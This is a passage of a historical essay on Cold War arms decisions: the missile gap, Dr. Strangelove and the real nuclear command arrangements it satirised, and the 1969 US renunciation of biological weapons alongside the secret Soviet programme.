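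Belfield suggests that the mistaken fear brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. Five years seems too long for development, since the United States was already testing Atlas before the Soviet announcement of August 1957. The fear explains the speed and size of the build-up better than it explains the decision to have ICBMs at all.

The Soviet Union then caught up. A declassified estimate on The Black Vault put its force at 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972. This time American analysts had guessed too low. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their forecasts in the 1960s missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. So the American build-up was probably one cause of the Soviet one, although the Soviet Union already wanted a larger force and had been waiting for a better missile.

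The link to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is more direct. In December 1960 Air Force intelligence warned of "a very critical twenty-four month period" in which the Soviet Union might feel strong enough to make the United States back down. Garthoff points out that a crisis did come within that period, but it arose from Soviet weakness and ended with the Soviet Union backing down. In 1961 the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles and hardly any ICBMs. The medium-range missiles could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory.

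Belfield thinks the Gilpatric speech may also have contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, by persuading Soviet leaders that Kennedy was a reckless militarist. Khrushchev had other motives, including protecting Cuba after the failed American-backed invasion of April 1961. He already knew about the imbalance the speech described, so it is hard to separate the speech's effect from that of the imbalance itself.

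### Whether the uncertainty justified caution

American officials had reasons to assume the worst. The CIA had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and the Soviet Union had successfully tested an ICBM before the United States did. Its leader claimed that the missiles were being mass-produced, and until 1961 nobody could show that he was lying. Garthoff describes the estimators' reasoning as a kind of insurance, because guessing too high would only leave the country over-insured, while guessing too low might lose it a war.

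Garthoff faults this argument for treating Soviet forces as fixed. He writes that American estimators almost never considered that the Soviet Union might build more missiles in response to American ones, partly because they saw Soviet forces as mainly offensive.

RAND had feared that the Soviet Union would gain the ability to carry out a successful first strike, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear the same of the United States. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. According to the magazine, some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed the United States would have enough missiles for a successful first strike by late 1963.

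Some precautions carried less of this risk. The United States could spread its bombers among more bases, keep some in the air and put missiles on submarines, so that a surprise attack could not easily destroy them. These steps protected its ability to retaliate however many missiles the Soviets had. Uncertainty about that number was a much better reason to take these steps than to build a thousand new ICBMs, which could also threaten the Soviet Union's missiles.

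The other sensible response was to gather better intelligence. Eisenhower authorised the U-2 and Corona, and within four years of Sputnik the United States had photographs good enough to correct the estimates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that a better assessment could have delayed the build-up, and notes that officials sidelined dissent from the Army and Navy. But the two services could not prove their case before the photographs arrived, and a president who relied on their view would have been gambling on the lowest estimate.

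After the photographs arrived, Ellsberg gave up the belief that had brought him to RAND. Air Force intelligence lowered its count of Soviet missiles but kept its view of Soviet aims, and it repeated its dissent about those aims in most estimates for the next thirty years.

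## Dr. Strangelove and the nuclear strategy it satirised

Columbia Pictures released Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* on 29 January 1964. In the film, an American general warns the president of a "mineshaft gap", which echoes the missile gap that the Kennedy administration had publicly disowned a little over two years before the release. Kubrick had planned a serious film of *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller by Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer. According to *Truth Stranger than Strangelove*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2004), Kubrick read more than fifty books, talked to about a dozen experts and found the subject so lunatic that he made a dark comedy instead.

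In the film, General Jack D. Ripper, who commands a base of B-52 bombers, believes that communists are fluoridating American water to poison the population. He orders his bombers, already in the air, to attack the Soviet Union under an emergency procedure called Plan R. Their radios now accept only messages that begin with a code he has told nobody, so President Merkin Muffley cannot recall them. General Buck Turgidson, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, urges Muffley to follow up with an all-out attack. Muffley instead telephones the Soviet premier and offers to help shoot the bombers down.

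The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his government has built a doomsday machine. If a nuclear bomb hits the Soviet Union, the machine will make the surface of the Earth uninhabitable for 93 years, and nobody can switch it off. A British officer works out Ripper's code, and the Air Force recalls every surviving bomber except one with a damaged radio, which drops its bomb. Dr. Strangelove, the president's German-born scientific adviser, proposes that a chosen few live in mineshafts.

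Daniel Ellsberg took an afternoon off from his work on nuclear policy in 1964 to see the film with a colleague. He told Kaplan that as they left he had said, "That was a documentary!" Ordinary viewers could not tell how much of it was true, because most of the relevant facts were secret.

### Plan R and the locks

General Turgidson has to explain Plan R to President Muffley, who has forgotten approving it. The plan lets a lower-ranking officer order retaliation if a surprise attack destroys Washington, so the Soviets cannot hope to escape punishment by killing the president. The government adopted it after a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility.

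The real government had a similar arrangement. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces it to March 1956, when Eisenhower asked for a policy on authorising the use of nuclear weapons in advance. Late that year he allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for a few senior commanders, including the heads of American forces in Europe and of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers. The instructions let them use nuclear weapons in an emergency that left no time to reach the president, or if an attack had killed him.

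Eisenhower tried to keep this authority narrow. In June 1958, according to a record published by Burr (2001), he said that giving it to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody. They could act only if an attack endangered American territory or major American forces, and only until they could reach the president or a successor. But the authority also covered conventional attacks, so if Soviet-bloc armies were overrunning American troops in Germany, the commander in Europe could respond with nuclear weapons.

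Ripper runs a single base, so the film greatly exaggerates how far down the authority to use nuclear weapons went. But officials had already raised the underlying worry. In January 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let Eisenhower's instructions stand, and they remained in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964, with the film already in cinemas, he recommended that President Johnson approve new instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

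Rules about who may give an order do little to stop an officer who is willing to lie, as Ripper does when he claims that war has begun. That would take a physical lock on the weapons, which the B-52s did not have. In a memoir quoted by Burr (2010), Don Clawson, who had flown B-52s, wrote that the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity amazed him.

From 1961 to 1968, according to Kaplan, SAC kept twelve armed B-52s in the air at all times. They flew towards the Soviet Union and turned back unless they received a coded order to attack. The Air Force called this procedure positive control, and the public called it fail-safe. It ensured that a broken radio could not start a war, but it gave less protection against a false order. Kaplan writes that a rogue general could have sent bombers to attack without the president. Burr claims only that bomber crews had some ability to use their weapons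 on their own initiative. Crews were supposed to authenticate any order before acting on it, so it is less clear that one base commander could have deceived a whole wing.

On 6 June 1962, almost twenty months before the film came out, Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons of American and allied forces under NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). Most of the weapons would work only after someone had entered a numerical code. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible purposes for the locks, the first of which was to guard against "an individual psychotic". He wrote that existing safeguards already did this in part and that the locks would probably complete the protection. He estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

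The order did not cover SAC's bombers in the United States, the kind that Ripper commands, and these did not get locks until the 1970s. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for SAC's missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report.

The Air Force insisted that Ripper's attack could not happen, and Kubrick put a disclaimer to that effect in the film. In 1963 the Air Force began a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, to show that no unauthorised launch could start a war. The documentary left out the crews' ability to act alone and the advance delegation of authority. Burr found no evidence that anyone ever showed it, and suspects that a film celebrating SAC's readiness for nuclear war no longer suited a president who wanted calmer relations with Moscow.

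### The doomsday machine

Kubrick took the doomsday machine from Herman Kahn, Ellsberg's colleague at RAND. Kahn described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which sold 30,000 copies in hardcover. He asked readers to imagine that the United States could build, for perhaps $10 billion, a device able to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer with sensors all over the country. If the computer detected, for instance, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the device.

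Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, certain to work, convincing to the enemy, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He found that the doomsday machine did very well on most of these criteria. It would cost less than the United States spent on defence in a few months, and an enemy would have no doubt about the result of an attack. But any failure would kill everyone, and nobody could intervene. Kahn reported that almost everyone he discussed it with rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who thought only about making deterrence as strong as possible.

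Kahn was really criticising existing policy. He asked how many lives it is right to stake on deterrence if it is wrong to stake the whole human race. He also described a "Homicide Pact Machine", which would automatically destroy only the two countries at war, and he thought that many people who relied on all-out retaliation wanted something very close to it. Air & Space Forces Magazine, introducing a reprint of the passage, says that Kahn wanted "some option between surrender and the end of the world", and that nobody was more opposed to doomsday thinking. Ellsberg recalls that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had built a doomsday machine or ever would.

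The film follows Kahn more closely than its reputation suggests. Strangelove tells the president that he commissioned a study of a doomsday machine from the "Bland Corporation" and concluded that it was not a practical deterrent. He admires the Soviet version anyway, because it removes "human meddling" and so makes the threat credible. When he asks why the Soviets kept it secret, the ambassador replies that the premier was going to announce it the following week.

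A secret deterrent cannot deter because an attacker acts on what he believes. Suppose a government values the gains from an attack at 10 and the losses from full retaliation at 100. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in ten, but it will attack if it thinks the chance is one in twenty. A secret doomsday machine makes retaliation certain but leaves the government's estimate at one in twenty, so the government attacks and everyone dies.

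The same objection applies to Plan R and to Eisenhower's instructions. Turgidson says Plan R was supposed to discourage the Soviets, but even the American president has forgotten it. Eisenhower kept his instructions secret partly because his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would restrict the use of nuclear weapons or expel American forces if they found out. Soviet planners may have guessed that such instructions existed. If they had not, the instructions could not have deterred an attack and could only have made retaliation more likely after one.

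Twenty years after the film, the Soviet Union built something that resembled its doomsday machine. The journalist David Hoffman describes the system, called Perimeter, in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. The version they put into service in 1985 depended on a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers could launch command rockets if the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, contact with their superiors had been lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. The rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

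Perimeter differed from the film's machine in two ways that Kahn would have thought important. People made the final decision, and it fired ordinary nuclear missiles instead of a device built to end human life, though a full Soviet attack would still have been catastrophic. As in the film, the Soviet government kept the system secret. The secrecy prevented Perimeter from deterring American leaders, but it was less absurd than it sounds because the system also reassured Soviet ones. A Soviet leader who trusted it did not have to launch at once on a doubtful warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

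### Turgidson's case for striking first

Turgidson argues that the bombers will probably get through and that the Soviets will then retaliate with everything they have, so the United States should destroy their airfields and missile bases first. He says the United States has five times as many missiles, and he cites an unofficial study predicting that a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of Soviet nuclear forces. He expects "no more than ten to twenty million killed, tops", compared with 150 million if the Soviets strike first, and calls the two results regrettable but distinguishable. Kaplan traces this to a chart in Kahn's book headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States".

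Turgidson's arithmetic is correct if one accepts his assumptions. Let *q* be the chance that the Soviets will retaliate in full if the United States does not strike. Waiting then kills an average of 150*q* million Americans and striking kills 20 million, so striking is better whenever *q* is above about 0.13. Turgidson treats *q* as 1. Muffley tries to make *q* as small as he can by telephoning the Soviet premier and giving away the American bombers' positions. Turgidson also leaves out the Soviet dead, and Muffley tells him that he is talking about mass murder. The figure of 20 million is wrong too, because an American attack would set off the doomsday machine, which nobody in the room yet knows about, and kill everyone.

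Many viewers would have recognised General Curtis LeMay, the cigar-chewing officer who had led SAC until 1957, in the film's generals. In September 1957 Robert Sprague, a director of the panel that produced the Gaither Report, visited LeMay's headquarters in Omaha. He describes the visit in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986). A map showed how long SAC's bombers had taken to leave their bases in a recent exercise. Sprague concluded that if the only warning came from radar stations detecting approaching Soviet bombers, no American bomber would get away in time.

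LeMay was not worried. He took Sprague to a room where messages were arriving from American aircraft flying around and over the Soviet Union. He said that if these messages showed the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them" before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay agreed, "but it's my policy".

Wiesner, who was on the same visit, remembered a different ending. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, he recalls LeMay making the same threat but adding that his job was to make it possible for the president to change the policy. Wiesner would not swear to the wording, and Sprague insisted that he had been alone with LeMay. David Jones, a former aide to LeMay and later chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was not there. In the archive's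 *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Jones, 1986*, he called it "absolutely wrong" to suggest that LeMay would have used nuclear weapons without the president's permission, but he thought Wiesner's version possible.

These recollections date from almost thirty years later, and Jones was defending a commander he admired. But Sprague also admired LeMay and had no obvious reason to make him sound insubordinate. Both witnesses agree that LeMay planned to strike first if he saw an attack coming. *Winning Armageddon*, a history of his years at SAC, also says he favoured striking first, but only once the enemy was clearly preparing to attack. The evidence that he would have done so without asking the president is much weaker, and he never tried to.

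LeMay's plan was more defensible than Turgidson's, because LeMay would have waited for the enemy to prepare an attack, whereas Turgidson wants to exploit a crisis that an American general has started. But LeMay had to recognise the preparations correctly. Lindley points out that Soviet commanders would probably put their own bombers on alert in any serious crisis. If they did this out of fear of an American attack, LeMay might have mistaken the precaution for the start of a Soviet one. SAC's vulnerability added to the danger, because a commander who expects to lose his bombers on the ground cannot wait long for better evidence.

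LeMay's remark amazed Sprague, but he was also relieved that the country had a man willing to strike first. He told nobody when he returned to Washington. On 7 November he spent fifteen minutes explaining to Eisenhower why SAC could not retaliate after a surprise attack, but by his own account he did not mention LeMay's intention. Sprague was a civilian whose job was to examine American defences, and he believed the Soviet threat was grave enough to excuse a general for ignoring national policy. Wiesner was shocked to learn that a force he had worked to strengthen for retaliation might be used to strike first.

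### The doomsday gap and the mineshaft gap

The ambassador explains that the Soviet Union could not keep up with the arms race, the space race and the peace race while its people wanted nylons and washing machines. A doomsday machine cost a small fraction of one year's defence spending. The deciding factor was a *New York Times* report that the Americans were working on one too, which made the Soviets fear a "doomsday gap". As far as the audience learns, the only American work on such a machine was the study in which Strangelove rejected the idea.

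Soviet leaders had made a similar mistake in 1948 about American work on the hydrogen bomb. Kubrick could not have known this, because the records were still secret, but he understood that a country might build a weapon because a rival had done a preliminary study of it.

Turgidson responds to the ambassador with envy: "Gee, I wish we had one of them doomsday machines". A second machine would be useless, since the first will already kill everyone. Comparing arsenals makes sense when the difference can affect who wins or whether either side can retaliate. In 1961, a force large enough to destroy all the enemy's missiles would have been a real advantage. A lead in numbers matters much less once each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and not at all once there is a doomsday machine.

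Near the end of the film, Strangelove calculates that several hundred thousand people could survive and breed in mineshafts, with ten women to each man. Turgidson immediately worries that the Soviets will do the same, try to seize American mineshafts and emerge in greater numbers after ninety years. "Mr. President," he says, "we must not allow a mineshaft gap!" Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador is secretly photographing the War Room. Neither Turgidson nor the ambassador has any reason left to compete, since their countries are about to disappear. Turgidson is therefore a jingoist in the strict sense. His earlier arguments for beating the Soviets were all about American survival, but he keeps making them when the United States no longer has a future.

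### Madmen and procedures

Ripper starts the war, but the disaster also depends on systems that were built for sensible reasons. Airborne alert protects the bombers from surprise attack, Plan R ensures that someone can retaliate, and the coded radios stop the Soviets from sending false recall orders. Lindley observes that delegating authority and blocking false messages each seem like good ideas, but together make Ripper's order almost impossible to reverse. The Soviets built the doomsday machine for a sensible reason too, to spend less on weapons.

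The crew of the last bomber are brave and skilled. They survive a missile, fly too low for radar, switch to a target they can still reach and repair the bomb doors by hand, so Muffley's attempt to help the Soviets shoot them down fails. Muffley is sane and decent, but he signed Plan R. In Kubrick's account, jingoism does most of its damage through people like Muffley and the crew, who do not share Ripper's beliefs but operate a system whose designers thought mainly about what the enemy might do.

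B-52 crashes scattered radioactive material in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, but no American officer ever launched an unauthorised nuclear attack. The film does little to explain why. Its government has nobody like Bundy, who warned of a rogue commander three years before the film came out, or Wiesner, who obtained a cost estimate and schedule for the means to stop one. Kubrick also gives Ripper sole possession of the recall code, which no competent planner would have allowed, and the plot needs a machine that nobody had built for one bomb to end the world.

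He may have been closer to the truth about the Soviet side than he knew. In *"Dr. Strangelove" at 40*, the historian Paul Boyer (2004) reports that a Soviet general told a conference in 1992 that the Soviet commander in Cuba had authority to use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked. During the crisis, Moscow told the commander not to use them without permission, but American officials planning an invasion did not know the weapons were there.

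### Reception and influence

The film cost $1.8 million, grossed more than five times that and received four Academy Award nominations. Bosley Crowther, the *New York Times* film critic, called it "the most shattering sick joke" he had ever come across and was troubled by its contempt for the whole defence establishment. The historian Lewis Mumford replied in a letter to the paper that the policy was sick, not the film, and welcomed the film as the first break in a Cold War "trance".

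There is little evidence that *Dr. Strangelove* changed policy. Kennedy had already ordered the NATO locks, the Air Force was in no hurry to fit them to its own bombers, and Johnson renewed the advance delegation weeks after the premiere. Fiction may have had more influence before the film was made. The strategist Thomas Schelling discussed *Red Alert* in a 1960 article on accidental war, so specialists were already thinking about George's plot when Wiesner wrote his memorandum, though the memorandum does not mention it. The London Review of Books' *Command and Control* credits *Red Alert*, the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe* and Kubrick's film with spreading the idea that a nuclear war could start by accident, and this effect on public fear is easier to show than an effect on policy.

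A common complaint is that the film shows madness without a way out, but its plot depends on particular faults that a government could correct. Boyer notes that in George's novel humanity survives and the shaken president promises to work for peace. Kubrick replaced this ending with a montage of nuclear explosions. Nobody in his War Room proposes an arms agreement or a different strategy, so a viewer could easily conclude that nothing can be done about people like these. But a lock on the bombs would have stopped Ripper, and a second officer with the recall code might have too. The Soviets could have announced their machine earlier or given it an off switch. None of these measures would have ended the arms race, but Wiesner's locks were a modest remedy of the same kind.

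Kahn became the person most people identified with Strangelove. A reviewer wrote in the New York Review of Books in the mid-1960s: "If Herman Kahn didn't exist, he would have to be invented". The reviewer added that Kahn was horrifying because he made people look at a danger their own political failures had created. When Kaplan asked him about Strangelove in 1981, Kahn said the character would not have lasted three weeks in the Pentagon because he was "too creative".

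Kahn had made a serious case for studying nuclear war in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He compared his critics to respectable Victorians who refused to discuss forced prostitution and so allowed it to continue. He argued that because nuclear weapons existed, leaders might one day have to decide what to do with them, and that if nobody had thought about it beforehand, they would choose between surrender and killing everyone they could. To people who found his calculations cold, he replied, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" Kahn thought a war that killed 20 million people would be a horror, but he considered it irresponsible to treat it as no different from one that killed 150 million.

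This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the subject should be left alone. It gives less reason to trust the numbers, since nobody had fought such a war and Turgidson's figure of 20 million dead depended on a study that had missed the most important Soviet weapon. Preparing to survive could also make war more likely. The Gaither panel, to which Kahn was a consultant, presented its plan for fallout shelters in November 1957. Wiesner recalled Dulles objecting that the Soviets would see Americans building shelters and suspect that they were "up to something".

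## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. By the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history.

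*Are you really in a race?* suggests that this was a "bioweapons gap", in which Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead and would cheat on any ban, and so raced against a programme that no longer existed. This would be the missile gap in reverse, with the Soviet Union as the mistaken side. Evidence that has come out since 1989 only partly supports this view.

### Meselson and the review of 1969

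The American programme had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, studied it in the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. On 30 April 1969 he testified to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in a closed session, published as *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). He said policy on these weapons had not received the farsighted analysis it deserved, partly because the programmes were shielded from Congress and the public. The committee's chairman, J. William Fulbright, admitted he knew very little about the subject.

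That same month Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, recommended a review by the National Security Council. According to the National Security Archive, he expected criticism of the programmes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and the review began on 28 May. The minutes of the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) show that Kissinger chaired a discussion on 30 October with officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the arms control agency. The study was ready on 10 November, and Nixon issued his decision fifteen days later.

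Kissinger had also heard from Meselson directly. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists a paper from that September among the unpublished articles Meselson wrote for Kissinger. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, Meselson (1969) estimated that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill people across several thousand square miles. Medicine would offer little defence because an attacker could choose among many diseases or mix them.

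Meselson argued that the United States did not need germ weapons. Their main strategic use would be to deter a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's population, and American nuclear forces already did that. The country would therefore "lose nothing by giving up the option to use them first". But it could lose a great deal if other countries acquired them, because germ weapons able to threaten a large city were much simpler and cheaper to get than nuclear ones. American development and testing made other governments less sure that nobody would use germ weapons, which gave those governments a reason to want their own.

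Meselson also considered germs meant to disable soldiers without killing them. Such weapons might kill far more people than intended, or disable too few to matter. He could imagine using them in an extreme case, such as rescuing a large American force trapped by enemy troops, but he thought the United States would gain more in the long run by discouraging all germ weapons.

This argument for restraint was based on security, and did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union or on thinking germ weapons more wicked than nuclear ones. Meselson used it to support a modest step, ratifying the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the first use of gas and germs in war but let countries make and keep them. Nixon went further, ending the offensive biological programme while keeping research on defence, and supporting a British draft treaty that would ban biological warfare. He also renounced the first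 use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals and promised to send the Protocol to the Senate.

Meselson's influence on the decision is hard to measure, because Laird had his own reasons for wanting a review and officials also doubted that the weapons were militarily useful. The day after the announcement, Meselson (1969) sent Nixon a telegram praising his "extraordinarily wise and courageous decision". In a covering letter to Kissinger, he mentioned that the *New York Times* had called him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour. He wrote that he would be glad if this were true, but he did not even know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived. Still, Meselson had put his case directly to the official running the review, whereas Szilard's 1945 petition never reached Truman.

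### A treaty without inspectors

Arms negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate ban on biological ones, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed on 10 April 1972 and which took effect in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that the superpowers removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for inspecting sites.

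The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so it could see any Soviet promise as a gain, even one it could not check. But the treaty gave it no good way to discover cheating. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge against the hydrogen bomb had relied on detecting test explosions, and germ weapons gave no similar signal. A laboratory working on them could look much like one making vaccines, and the Soviet Union tested its weapons on an island in the Aral Sea.

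### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. It later expanded the programme by adding a new organisation, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise but answered to a directorate of the defence ministry. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the country already had a large industry using microbes to make drugs and food supplements, which provided convincing cover. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes it in *Biohazard* as the hub of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, puts the whole programme's staff at 65,000, including those working under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

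Biopreparat's scientists genetically engineered bacteria and viruses to make them more useful as weapons, for example by making them resistant to antibiotics or harder to diagnose, but the weapons in storage in 1990 still contained ordinary strains. Other parts of the programme worked on diseases of livestock and crops. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready for a major war, and Leitenberg writes that together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

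The Soviet Union's intended targets are unclear. Zilinskas suggests that planners may have wanted to spread disease among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. Leitenberg objects that the military had only sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for an ICBM. The weapons could have reached western Europe and China, and many of the scientists the two men interviewed named China as the target.

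In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military biological plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over a residential area. They killed at least 68 people, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat.

They kept to this story for over a decade. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal Soviet papers on what followed. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and saying that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. In May, after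 the American and British ambassadors protested, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world.

Gorbachev knew that the programme existed, and Leitenberg writes that he repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. Under American pressure, his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year. Yeltsin promised to end it. In September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open its military biological sites, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. The Russian government later withdrew Yeltsin's admission and now says that all the work was defensive.

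### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet military's papers on the decision are still secret, and the Biopreparat scientists who later spoke to Western researchers had lacked the clearance to know how the leadership reached it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas spent more than ten years on their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), but could not settle what the programme was for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

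All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings claiming that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of them found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet leadership had already approved the programme's expansion by then, so his doubts cannot explain it.

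Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told their subordinates. Military intelligence had often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. The usual story was that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, so a tour of closed army laboratories could not disprove it. Soviet intelligence found no such work in the next twenty years, but the Soviet programme continued.

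The American government had itself encouraged Soviet suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of the year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

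The false messages arrived while Soviet officials were deciding whether to expand the programme, so they could have influenced the decision. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" and wrote that it might have led to a large expansion of work on anthrax. But after interviewing former officials and managers, Leitenberg concluded that it did not affect the larger decision to violate the treaty. He also notes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, though these are weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier, and his interviews are stronger. Both judgements can be true if the deception enlarged one part of a programme that would have grown anyway.

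Soviet scientists and officers had their own reasons to want the expansion. Until 1964 the government had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up. Colleagues credited him with saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but nearly all the scientists interviewed considered him the programme's most influential advocate. Pasechnik heard from friends that Ovchinnikov had written to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the new biology was vital to national defence. Heisenberg had made a similar appeal for his uranium research in 1942.

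Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme. In the late 1960s Smirnov faced opponents in the defence ministry who thought the programme was ineffective and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Their argument was close to Meselson's, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably answered that Nixon was lying. If so, the claim that the Americans were cheating helped him defeat colleagues who wanted the Soviet Union to show the same restraint.

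The interests of the institutions that ran the Soviet programme explain more of its history than fear of the Americans does. The programme began when no other country had a biological weapons programme, and it survived the Cold War. In January 1992 the military officials in charge advised Yeltsin to continue it, and they kept their jobs after he promised to dismiss them. But Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had to persuade other officials, and the supposed American programme was a useful argument. Some of those they persuaded probably did believe that the Americans had one.

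The General Staff may also have wanted a weapon that its enemies did not know about and could not defend against. If it valued that advantage highly enough, better information about the Americans would not have stopped the Soviet programme, just as knowing the other player's choice does not change a player's best move in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The case for and against stopping alone

At the hearing in April 1969, Senator Stuart Symington asked Meselson whether he wanted the United States to develop no such weapons even if the Soviets were developing them, as in fact they were. Fulbright cut in to say that Meselson was there to inform the committee, not to recommend anything, and Meselson said only that he favoured continuing some research.

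Opponents of unilateral restraint can fairly say that the Soviet Union did not follow the American example. It expanded its biological weapons programme, signed a treaty banning such programmes and lied about its own for twenty years. NATO countries were poorly prepared for the diseases the Soviet Union had turned into weapons. The treaty may have helped the Soviet Union by making Western governments less suspicious.

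The secret Soviet programme does not show that the United States should have kept its own. American nuclear forces could still retaliate for a biological attack, as Meselson had argued, and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States or its allies. A real American programme would have made Smirnov's false argument true, and it might have given his scientists more to copy. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied American bomblets from published reports.

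Meselson was therefore right that the United States could safely give up biological weapons, even though its restraint did not make the Soviet Union do the same. He had mainly hoped to discourage countries without nuclear weapons from building germ weapons, and it is difficult to know how many would otherwise have done so. His argument also depended on the American nuclear deterrent, so it would not reassure a country that had no other way to deter an attack, or one facing a weapon that could destroy its ability to retaliate.

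The United States could have made its decision safer without producing more germ weapons. It could have ended the deception in November 1969, and it could have fought for the British inspection clause, though the Soviet government would probably have refused to sign a treaty that included it. It also needed better intelligence. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe what American agencies knew about the Soviet programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

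## How the superpowers came to accept limits, 1958-1987

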